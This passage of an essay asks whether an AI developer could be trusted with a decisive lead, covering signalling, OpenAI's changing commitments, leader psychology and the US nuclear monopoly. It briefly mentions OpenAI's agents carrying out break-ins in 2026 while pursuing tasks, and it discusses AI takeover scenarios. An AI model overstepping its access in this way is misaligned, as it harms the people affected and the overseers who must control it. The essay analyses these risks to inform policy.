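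In the earlier test for permitting a lead, a leader that halved a 20 percent accident risk was acceptable only if its chance of misuse was below about 16 percent. Suppose that untrustworthy developers always misuse a lead and trustworthy ones never do. The demanding signal then passes the test because it leaves a 12.5 percent chance of misuse, while the safety policy fails because it leaves a 40 percent chance.

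Many weak signals can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, meaning that among developers of the same type, sending one doesn't make sending another more likely. Five independent signals, each as good as the safety policy, would raise the probability to 88 percent. But a policy, a pledge, a conference speech, an open letter and a new safety web page may all result from one decision to improve the company's image. If every developer that does one of these things does all five, the last four add no information and the probability stays at 60 percent.

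Demanding signals can also overlap. Starting from even odds, two independent signals at 7 to 1 would raise the probability that a developer is trustworthy to 98 percent. However, an untrustworthy developer that has already sent one of them is probably willing to do a lot to appear trustworthy, and may well send the other. The observer should therefore estimate how likely each type is to send the second signal once it has sent the first. If those probabilities are 95 percent for trustworthy developers and 80 percent for untrustworthy ones, the second signal raises the probability of trustworthiness only from 87.5 to 89 percent.

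Nobody knows the true percentages for AI companies, because there are few such companies and none has yet had the chance to misuse a decisive advantage. The percentages also depend on how much a developer can gain by being believed. If the gain were so large that 60 percent of untrustworthy developers would send the demanding signal, instead of 10 percent, the signal would raise the probability that a developer is trustworthy to only 54 percent.

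### Good behaviour until the lead is won

An untrustworthy developer has a strong reason to behave well until it gains a decisive advantage, because that advantage would be so valuable. Yoder describes the same problem with rising states. While a state is weak, it cooperates whatever its long-term aims, because others can punish it and may stop its rise if it reveals hostile aims too early. In the early 2000s, China mostly cooperated with US-led institutions, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have had good reason to do the same. The greediest states may still reveal their aims by taking what they can immediately, so a record of good behaviour helps to rule out hostile actors who are impatient, but not those willing to wait.

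In economists' models, advisers may similarly earn their clients' trust in order to exploit it later. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that exploitation in such models typically follows a period of trust-building and destroys trust from then on. The prospect of losing trust normally deters exploitation, but it would be much less of a deterrent for a developer that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

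The United States might one day have to convince its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them as independent states. Patell and Guest model this problem. In their model, the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a rival has to choose whether to attack first without knowing whether the United States is restrained or aggressive.

Suppose an attack would do 10 units of harm to the United States, and that dominating the rival is worth 100 units to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained United States would sacrifice up to 10 units for a signal that prevented the attack. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 110, because it would avoid the attack and also gain the 100. The aggressive type would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained type would accept, so the signal doesn't show which type sent it. Kydd's condition for reassurance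 fails here because the untrustworthy actor has more to gain from being trusted.

Intentions may also change. A company can replace its chief executive, and a chief executive who sincerely means to share power may feel differently once they have the chance to keep it. Nobody has ever held the kind of power a decisive advantage would bring, so past conduct is a poor guide. Even someone who knew a developer's present intentions perfectly could not be sure how it would behave after winning. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) identifies this problem as one cause of war. A rising power can't make a binding promise to be kind once it is dominant, so a declining power may prefer to fight while it still can.

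Patell and Guest think reassurance may be easier in practice. Rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up eventually, so modest signals might be enough to keep them from attacking. This is encouraging for peace, but a rival may hold back only because it thinks war would be worse than the risk, without having good evidence that the leader is trustworthy.

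### Constraints that don't depend on motives

The same model gives a different result when the United States limits its own future choices. Suppose it would suffer a penalty of at least 100 if it dominated its rival, and no penalty otherwise. An aggressive United States would then gain nothing from domination, so both types agree to the penalty and neither dominates. The rival is therefore safe from domination even though it still can't tell which type it faces. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often confused signalling, which reveals what an actor wants, with commitment, which restricts what it will do later.

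It is hard to find a penalty that is large enough and still works after the leader has won. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a defeated adversary could do little about it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Even a huge loss by today's standards might seem small to a state with very powerful AI, and the United States might try to take the chips back by force. But it would have to act against its rival and the host at once, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

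A more ambitious approach would make misuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Outsiders would have to verify that the systems do refuse, that the leader has no secret system without the restriction, and that the restricted systems won't help build an unrestricted successor. Developers can't yet make their models refuse reliably, and the tools outsiders would use to check such claims are at an early stage.

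Constraints also make motives harder to judge. A developer under strong supervision has good reason to behave well whatever its motives, so years of good conduct would reveal little about how it would act without supervision. Such a record would be a weak reason to relax the supervision, because an untrustworthy developer could have produced it too.

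## Which goals and which leaders would make a lead safer?

As long as nobody can reliably stop a developer from misusing its lead, a lot depends on what its leaders want to do with it. They might want profit, an advantage for their country, or a world remade to their own plan. Or they might intend to give up the lead.

A company that seeks profit has no particular wish to rule anyone, and it has good reason not to try while it depends on customers and courts. But a company with a decisive strategic advantage could gain more by taking what it wants than by selling products, so the profit motive protects other people only while the lead is modest. A developer that seeks national advantage may treat its own country's citizens well and still threaten everyone else, so those citizens and foreigners could reasonably disagree about whether to permit its lead.

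A developer with a vision for the whole world can be dangerous even if the vision is attractive. Someone who sincerely expects their plan to end poverty has a strong reason to override the people who object to it. Tom Davidson writes in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), "All consequentialists want to take over!" Consequentialists judge actions only by their results, and most results are easier to achieve with more power. Davidson thinks people refrain from seizing power mainly because they respect law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly because their long-term goals are good. If he is right, whoever decides whether to allow a head start should care more about whether the developer would accept being outvoted on its plan than about how good the plan sounds.

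A sincere intention to give up the lead is the most reassuring of these aims. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race that left no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. In the 2013 race model, removing a close competitor in this way would make the leader safer.

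The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But it doesn't explain whose values the other project should be aligned with, how much safety work would make it safety-conscious, or who would decide these questions. OpenAI would presumably judge its own competitor, when it had the most to lose by approving. The Charter also leaves the details of assistance to "case-by-case agreements", so OpenAI could hand over all its computing power or lend a few researchers.

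The suggested trigger for OpenAI to help a rival is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but this is only a "typical" condition that "might" apply. If OpenAI put a rival's chance at 45 percent, it would not have to help, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the right figure was 55. The trigger also works badly in a race as close as the present one, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all pass the threshold at about the same time, and it would be unclear who should help whom.

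A more basic limitation is that the promise applies only when OpenAI is behind. The Charter also commits OpenAI, in general terms, to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", but it has no procedure for sharing control if OpenAI wins. The assist clause might even help somebody else gain a huge lead. The clause is therefore mostly a promise about preventing accidents, and anyone deciding whether to permit a lead can learn much less from it about what OpenAI would do with one.

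### Is the promise still in force?

On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They don't include the earlier promise to stop competing. The nearest thing is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This could be more useful than the earlier promise because it would also apply when OpenAI was ahead. But it has no trigger, and OpenAI only expects to do this rather than committing to it.

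News reports and OpenAI's own website give different impressions of what happened to the Charter. In the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) treats the new principles as an update of the 2018 Charter and reports that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Two months later, on 24 June, OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, with the assist clause unchanged and a promise that the Charter would guide the company throughout the development of AGI. Earlier that month, OpenAI (2026) had described its work in its public policy agenda as guided by the five new principles.

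Most likely, OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise but no longer counts it among its main commitments. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but the document in which he said so doesn't mention the clause or explain its absence. A rival would be unwise to rely on OpenAI's help.

The new principles address power more directly than the Charter did. Altman warns that a handful of companies could end up controlling superintelligence, and he wants democratic processes, not just AI labs, to settle the key decisions. In a blog post that Desmarais quotes, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things" and proposed that nobody should have the ring. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) points out that OpenAI is itself among the industry's most powerful companies and may be reacting to political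 pressure. Altman's main remedy, giving everyone access to AI, also falls short of his aim, because a company can sell access to billions of people and still keep its best model for itself.

### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI has also changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, according to Gioino (2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Every version up to 2023 mentioned safety and described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 drops both and gives the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI says the new words serve the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it will be harder to hold the company's boards accountable for safety if their mission doesn't mention it.

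The missing word "safely" is weak evidence that the leaders' aims changed in 2024, though Ebrahim's point about accountability is a good one. The new sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which OpenAI wrote when it was a small non-profit. That mission also lacked the word "safely", though the next sentence promised to build "safe and beneficial AGI". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, joked that dropping the phrase about financial return meant OpenAI could finally focus on the need for returns. That change may be more revealing than the loss of "safely", since it came as OpenAI was restructuring to give investors a larger role.

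### Leaders with malevolent traits

Good principles offer little protection if the person in charge doesn't believe in them. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are most worried about people with very high levels of at least some of four overlapping traits:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
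- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt.
- Sadism: pleasure in making others suffer.

They see these traits in Hitler, Stalin and Mao. A leader with these traits would be more likely to misuse a lead. Such a leader would also be more likely to cause an accident, because the traits go together with extreme risk-taking and he or she might ignore warning signs.

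The historical evidence is hard to interpret. Biographers look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and extreme ideologies or political instability may explain their atrocities better than personality. But Althaus and Baumann point to people who rose within fairly autocratic systems and ruled much more benignly, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risks, such as great-power war, "fairly weak".

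People who run leading projects probably differ from the general population, because those who crave power try harder to get it and a talent for manipulation may help them succeed. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Such selection can make even a rare trait fairly common among leaders. Suppose that 1 person in 100 would use a decisive advantage to seize power, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to run a leading AI project. They would then make up about 9 percent of those running such projects. Nobody knows the real numbers, and studies of managers and politicians may not apply to AI companies, which also attract people who are worried about the technology.

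Screening could help, but the most dangerous people are the hardest to catch. Psychologists mostly measure these traits with interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Many studies of psychopaths use prison inmates, so they leave out psychopaths who haven't been caught. Deceiving former colleagues is harder than lying on a questionnaire, though a candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Althaus and Baumann suggest learning from top-secret security clearances, for which investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours. A background check might expose a reckless bully, but would probably miss a patient schemer. Althaus and Baumann also hope for brain-based tests, but these would need major scientific progress, and a government could misuse them by declaring its opponents psychopaths.

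### Does power change people?

A leader who was trustworthy when appointed could become less so. Observing real leaders can't show whether power causes this, because corrupt people may be better at getting power. Experimenters avoid the problem by assigning power at random.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested how power affects leaders, using Swiss business students and real money. In the first experiment, 162 students acted as leaders and decided how much they and their followers would earn. A leader could keep the default payments, share more equally, or take an antisocial option in which the followers lost 6 points for every 5 the leader gained. Leaders with one follower and these three options had a predicted 39 percent chance of behaving antisocially. The chance rose to 78 percent for leaders who had three followers and an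 additional, even more selfish option.

Some of this increase may have causes other than power. The extra option was far more profitable, so it was also more tempting. Having more followers also spread the same total loss over three people, which may have made the loss feel less harmful. More followers alone raised the chance to 61 percent, and the extra option alone raised it to 59 percent.

In a second experiment, with 168 leaders, everyone first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent chose the antisocial option. The leaders then made 15 decisions, during which some gained more followers and options. Among leaders who had rejected the antisocial option beforehand, 47 percent of those with little power never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer antisocial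 choices at the start, but power still affected them. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone, although a study of this size is weak evidence for a claim about hormones.

Other research is less gloomy. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combines results from 813 samples and 269,534 participants. Power was associated with more positive emotion, more attention to rewards and less inhibited behaviour. The lead researcher, Tyler Sabey, says in *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that power works like caffeine, strengthening the tendencies a person already has. Powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive and take risks. This makes choosing the right leader very important, though the Swiss result on honesty suggests that choosing well may not be enough.

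*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combines results on helping, sharing and cooperation from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. Feeling powerful had no significant overall effect. But when other people could see the behaviour, power made it more generous, by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see, the estimate was 0.37 standard deviations in the selfish direction, with a margin of error that just includes zero. If this pattern is real, a powerful leader's public generosity is poor evidence of what they do in private. However, the two estimates are based on only 10 and 13 results respectively, and the paper's tables contain several apparent sign errors, with negative effects listed beside entirely positive ranges.

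Some famous findings in the psychology of power have held up badly. One is that power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a failed attempt to repeat the original study. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, got mixed results compatible with no effect. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* reports that powerful people condemned cheating more but cheated more themselves. Its co-author Diederik Stapel fabricated data in other papers. According to *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, another co-author, Lammers, says that a committee cleared this paper.

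Power may weaken the respect for rules that Davidson says keeps people from seizing it. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, describes earlier studies in which people with more power tended to switch from reasoning by rules to reasoning by outcomes when this benefited them. A leader who changed in this way could sincerely believe that breaking a promise to share power was best for everyone.

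All these experiments involve small amounts of power, usually held briefly, so their effect sizes are little guide to how someone would behave with a decisive advantage. They give a modest reason to expect that power would make leaders less restrained. No study comes close to showing that a particular kind of person would be immune to this effect.

### Would a human dictator be better than a rogue AI?

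The earlier test for permitting a lead counts a disastrous accident and a seizure of power as equally bad. In what Forethought labels a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that a bad human ruler would be worse than an AI system that had escaped control, though many people assume the opposite.

Evolution and everyday life often reward people for being selfish, whereas developers train AI systems to be kind and honest and can monitor them much more closely. Davidson therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. But the comparison that matters is between an AI that would seize power and a human who would. A takeover by an AI would show that its training had gone badly wrong. Davidson thinks its values might still be fairly good, because the training would mainly have failed to make it accept human control.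 A human who seized power would probably be self-obsessed and might be vengeful or sadistic, traits that developers have no reason to train into an AI.

Davidson also raises objections to this argument. A dictator with nothing left to fear would have less reason to mistreat people. Developers will also increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks that reward completing the task, which could give the systems goals that are worth little to humans. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 look more like the single-minded pursuit of a task than like kindness.

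Readers raised further objections in the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One replied that if AI is hard to align, that difficulty makes a takeover more likely and also makes the AI's values worse. Another pointed out that neural networks often learn goals their trainers didn't intend, such as identifying rulers in medical images instead of tumours. An AI with unpredictable goals might well wipe out humanity, but hardly any competent human wants to do that.

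A third reader doubted that human rulers are so safe, because every ruler so far, even Hitler, has needed followers, and a dictator with an AI workforce might not. The reply was that most human desires, including the desire to be feared, involve other people, and that the survivors of even a terrible regime might eventually recover. This seems a strong reason to consider extinction worse than most dictatorships, but it is weaker if the dictator is sadistic or uses advanced technology to rule forever.

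The disagreement affects how trustworthy a leader needs to be. In the earlier example of a lead that halves a 20 percent accident risk, the highest acceptable misuse risk was about 16 percent. If misuse is only half as bad as an accident, the limit rises to about 27 percent. If misuse is twice as bad, it falls to 10 percent. The leader's values therefore matter both for the chance that it would seize power and for how bad life would be if it did.

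### How many people should share the power?

Even well-meaning leaders might be the wrong people to decide the future if there are very few of them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that roughly 10,000 to 1 million powerholders would be best for the very long-term future, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do.

One reason is that people who would devote most of their resources to the right values may be rare. The essay's guesses range from 1 person in 4 to 1 in a million. In its model, most people don't care much about distant galaxies, but these people compete for them with "rivals", who want to use them for something incompatible. If each of these two competing groups makes up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected share of the galaxies that goes to the right values depends on the number of powerholders as follows.

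| Number of powerholders | Expected share used for the right values |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% |

Larger groups can also make better bargains. Suppose everyone values a shared good a thousandth as much as their own favourite project. Paying for it is then worthwhile only if at least 1,000 people agree to contribute, because each contributor benefits from what all the others spend. Powerholders may also think more carefully if they have equals who disagree with them, because a lone dictator may hear only from people afraid to argue. Most of the benefit from disagreement comes from the first 10 to 100 people.

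The main drawback of including more people is a higher chance that one of them would destroy everything. When the first model includes this danger, the best number of people is about 10,000. According to the essay, it is rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, but anyone who disagrees has a reason to prefer a smaller group, or perhaps a single careful leader.

These numbers depend on guesses about how common different kinds of people are, and on the assumption that there is a correct set of values to find. Forethought expects the best number to be higher than the models suggest, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it.

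A single ruler could try to get the benefits of diversity by asking AI advisers to make the best case for every known value system. By the essay's guess, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would go that far, so anyone deciding whether to allow the head start could not count on it. A developer's leadership team is far smaller than 10,000 people, and its members usually have more in common than strangers do. This is a reason to prefer leaders who intend to hand power to a large and varied public over leaders with an admirable plan of their own.

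## Why did the United States not exploit its nuclear monopoly?

The closest historical parallel to a large AI lead is probably the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. In that time, American officers planned attacks on dozens of Soviet cities in case of war, and some prominent people wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build a bomb of its own, but the United States never did. Whether this is reassuring depends on the reason, because an aggressive country would also have held back if it expected to lose, or to suffer too much even if it won.

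### Few bombs and few ways to deliver them

After the attacks on Japan, the United States ended 1945 with two bombs, and its stockpile grew slowly for the next two years. The table below combines counts from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* with details from Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) and Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

| Year | Bombs | State of the bomber force | What war planners wanted |
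|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | Strategic Air Command starts work in March | 196 bombs for 17 cities, half of them in reserve |
| 1947 | 13 | 22 bombers able to carry atomic bombs | 34 bombs on 24 cities, and enough left to repeat the attack |
| 1948 | 50 | First long-range B-36s, not yet able to carry atomic bombs | At least 70 bombs, to destroy most Soviet oil production |
| 1949 | 170 | 44 percent of aircraft ready for combat | 147 bombs on 70 cities, later 220 on 104 |

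Hardly anyone knew these numbers at the time, and even most of the planners did not. In 1947, David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency in charge of the bombs, told President Truman how few there were, and Truman was visibly shocked. As late as 1949, Senator Brien McMahon asked in a speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", as the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) records. Only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others could have answered him.

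Using the bombs would also have been difficult, and Battle describes American atomic power before 1950 as largely "a paper tiger". The Strategic Air Command, the bomber force responsible for atomic attacks, did not have custody of the bombs. Crews would have had to fly them in pieces to bases in England, Egypt or Okinawa, because the B-29 bomber could not reach its targets from America. Even the few 6,000-foot runways in Britain were inadequate for the B-29, and during the Soviet blockade of Berlin much of the cargo fleet was supplying the city. Air force leaders quietly accepted that crews would have to make one-way trips to some targets. Crews might not have found those targets, since their information was out of date and the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union.

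Most planners thought of the bomb as a more powerful version of Second World War bombing. They expected to destroy Soviet industry first and hoped that the will to fight would then collapse (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). In 1949, a panel under General H. R. Harmon studied a plan involving 133 bombs and concluded that even a perfect attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the people (report published in Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Soviet troops could still have taken parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

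The attack would have cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It would also have killed 2.7 million people, according to a projection that the Naval History and Heritage Command cites. The panel thought the attack might unite the survivors behind their government, but still favoured using the bomb early in any war because it saw no other way to do serious damage quickly.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly but not a decisive strategic advantage. In 1948 the Soviet Union had 175 divisions and its Eastern European allies had another 75, while the West had fewer than 20. The Soviet Union could have answered an atomic attack by occupying much of Europe. This counts against Grace's suggestion in the 2014 reading group that the United States might plausibly have used its monopoly to dominate the world, at least with the forces it had.

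### Threats and proposals for a first strike

American leaders did try to exploit the monopoly in negotiations. Truman expected it to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his "hip pocket" if the Soviets kept stalling. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had hoped to trade atomic information for more liberal rule inside the Soviet Union.

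Neither approach worked. Stimson gave up on the trade by September, and by the end of the year Byrnes had realised that the bomb was not helping and had turned to international control. The Soviets presumably doubted that the United States would bomb a recent ally over the terms of a peace settlement.

Others wanted to go much further and use force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe list Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviets accepted international control of atomic energy. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was sympathetic to pacifism, wanted to threaten war. One audience member recalled him arguing that the two powers would fight sooner or later, and that the war would be far worse once both had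 the bomb.

The idea of striking first came closest to becoming policy in December 1947. A board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States rethink what counts as aggression, so that it could strike a country preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the report to the White House with these paragraphs in brackets, because only the president could decide the question. They did not argue against the change. In a covering letter, the defence secretary, James Forrestal, wrote about ordering atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack, using the word to mean a first strike.

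Truman did not adopt the proposal. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that the memoirs apply later ideas about deterrence to these years, when military planners were mainly thinking about how to win. Truman's words and actions at the time are therefore better evidence of his reasons.

### Why the United States held back

The most obvious explanation is that the United States had too few bombs and bombers. Truman knew this from 1947, though most of the people who called for war did not. But the shortage was partly his own choice. In 1948 he limited the military budget to about $15 billion when the services had asked for $29 billion. A government set on domination would probably have built bombs and bombers faster.

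The United States also held back after it had plenty of bombs. It had 299 in 1950 and 841 in 1952, far more than the Soviet Union, but it would still have struggled to deliver them. In February 1950, military evaluators found that the Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the flights in its latest plan. They expected it to lose half its bombers in a daytime attack and a third in a night attack. Weakness therefore remains a good explanation for American restraint throughout the monopoly and for at least the first months after it.

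War-weariness mattered too. Americans wanted their soldiers home, so Truman and other politicians shrank the armed forces. Public support for a preventive war did not grow much until after 1950. In February of that year, *Newsweek* reported that some members of Congress were beginning to discuss the idea, which had been almost forbidden. However, Zaidi and Dafoe mention a 1947 poll in which a majority was willing to start an atomic war. The public may have been less opposed to using the bomb than to fighting another long ground war.

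There is some direct evidence of moral restraint. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible", according to Malloy. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, he refused defence officials' request to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, telling them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and was used to wipe out "women and children and unarmed people". These remarks are more convincing than the memoirs because Truman made them in private, the second time to people who wanted the opposite decision. But he had also ordered the use of the bomb, and he later approved a much bigger stockpile and the hydrogen bomb.

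Not everyone in the government shared Truman's scruples. Gentile found that the planners who wrote one war plan regarded civilian suffering as a bonus. Civilian control mattered because it gave someone with scruples the power to refuse. But Truman reserved the decision to use the bomb for the president, so civilian control was a check only on the generals. A more aggressive president could have used the same authority to order an attack.

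Concern for allies probably also discouraged an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even a limited strike would probably have led to a general war, in which the Soviet Union would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They estimate that hundreds of thousands of people in allied countries, perhaps millions, would have died, though they call the figures crude and have no clear source for them. The United States also needed allied bases to reach many of its targets, so Britain could have made an attack much harder by refusing to take part. The evidence for this concern is less direct than for Truman's moral doubts, because it comes mostly from war plans and not from anything Truman said about his reasons.

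American leaders may also have thought they had plenty of time. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin traces American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that it would probably take 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in secret. Two physicists, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, estimated about five years in 1946. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

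People with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviets would get the bomb. Unlike most other forecasters, Groves knew that the Americans and their partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. A shortage of uranium did slow the Soviets down, but Groves underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice to get the bomb and did not seem to consider how much Soviet spies had learned. Soviet leaders seem to have taken the danger of an American attack seriously. In 1947 they hinted that they already had the secret of the bomb, which might discourage an attack. They then kept quiet about their first test to avoid provoking one before they had a stockpile.

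A mistaken forecast could explain why Truman felt no urgency before 1949, but not why he still did not attack after learning of the Soviet test. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he might have considered a strike before the test if he had known how close it was. They base this partly on the claim that he briefly considered one in 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. But Eisenhower had succeeded him by then, so Truman could not have considered it as president.

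Several of these explanations would have been enough on their own. A war would have been hard to win and would have put American allies in great danger, so an aggressive government might well have waited too. Suppose that 95 percent of well-meaning governments and 75 percent of aggressive ones would have held back in the same position. Someone who began with even odds that the United States was well-meaning should raise that probability from 50 percent to only about 56 percent after seeing it hold back. Truman's private remarks are better evidence that he meant well than the fact that he didn't attack.

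### The broken promise to Britain

The monopoly also tested whether a leader would keep sharing with a partner that had helped it get ahead. Britain started the first serious bomb programme but later paused it because the war made other demands on its resources, and moved its expertise into the Manhattan Project as a junior partner.

In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would pool their work on the atomic bomb and never use it against each other. Neither country would use the bomb against anyone else, or share information about it, without the other's consent. Britain let the American president decide its share of any postwar industrial benefits. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it.

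In August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act. It put atomic energy under civilian control and prohibited the government from sharing information about atomic weapons with other countries, including Britain. Britain had restarted its own programme after Hiroshima and had to continue largely alone. In January 1948, it gave up its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb, in return for limited technical cooperation. It tested its first bomb in October 1952.

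Congress did not set out to betray Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreement to cooperate secret from most policymakers, including Truman, who ignored it when he found out. Legislators were mainly arguing about whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy, and news of Soviet spies in early 1946 had made secrecy more popular. Sharing with Britain was risky, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. But the Americans did not discover this until years after passing the act.

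Britain mistakenly handed over its expertise in return for a secret promise that depended on two leaders staying in office. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and British voters removed Churchill that July. A company that merged its AI project with the leading developer's would be in a similar position if it had only an assurance from that developer's chief executive. It would need rights that a new chief executive had to respect, and a new national security law might override even a sound contract.

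### The offer to the Soviet Union

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In January 1946, Byrnes set up a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. Lilienthal joined it. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the report, which the committee completed in March.

The consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough, because a country could use much of the same equipment for power stations and for bombs. They wanted a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could build their own power stations and run them on fuel that the authority had "denatured", or made unsuitable for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed, no country would suddenly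 be far ahead.

The transition would have happened in stages:

1. Countries would set up the authority and begin to share information about their atomic programmes.
2. The authority would gradually take over mines, factories and other facilities, including the American ones.
3. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end.

Until the authority was working, the United States could continue its atomic programme. The report gave no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and did not settle whether the United Nations would destroy the existing ones or keep them. The report also relied on being able to denature fuel, but nobody has found a reliable way to do this.

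Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and changed it substantially before presenting it in June. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded with a very different plan a few days later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
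|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Countries share information in stages | The authority surveys Soviet resources | Countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end | Kept through most of the transition | Destroyed at the start |
| Mines and plants | The authority owns the mines and runs dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants, and private industry keeps a larger role | Each country keeps its own |
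| If a country cheats | Plants in many countries prevent a sudden advantage | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack, with no veto | Each country punishes violations under its own law, and the veto remains |

Baruch's version asked the Soviets to reveal their most valuable secrets first, while the Americans gave up little. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviets had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the Soviets had. Under the plan, the United States would learn both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

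The Soviets had several reasons to refuse. Inspectors could have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit, and letting foreigners travel around the country could have weakened the regime. The United States and its friends had a majority at the United Nations, so a Soviet adviser expected any international authority to be "in reality, probably… American". *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs during most of the transition. Baruch made the dispute worse by insisting on abolishing the veto. The veto mattered less than he thought, because other countries could punish a major power that broke the agreement only by threatening war, whatever the voting rules were.

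Gromyko's proposal was just as one-sided. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, with no reliable way to know whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. Historians believe the Soviets never expected the Americans to accept it.

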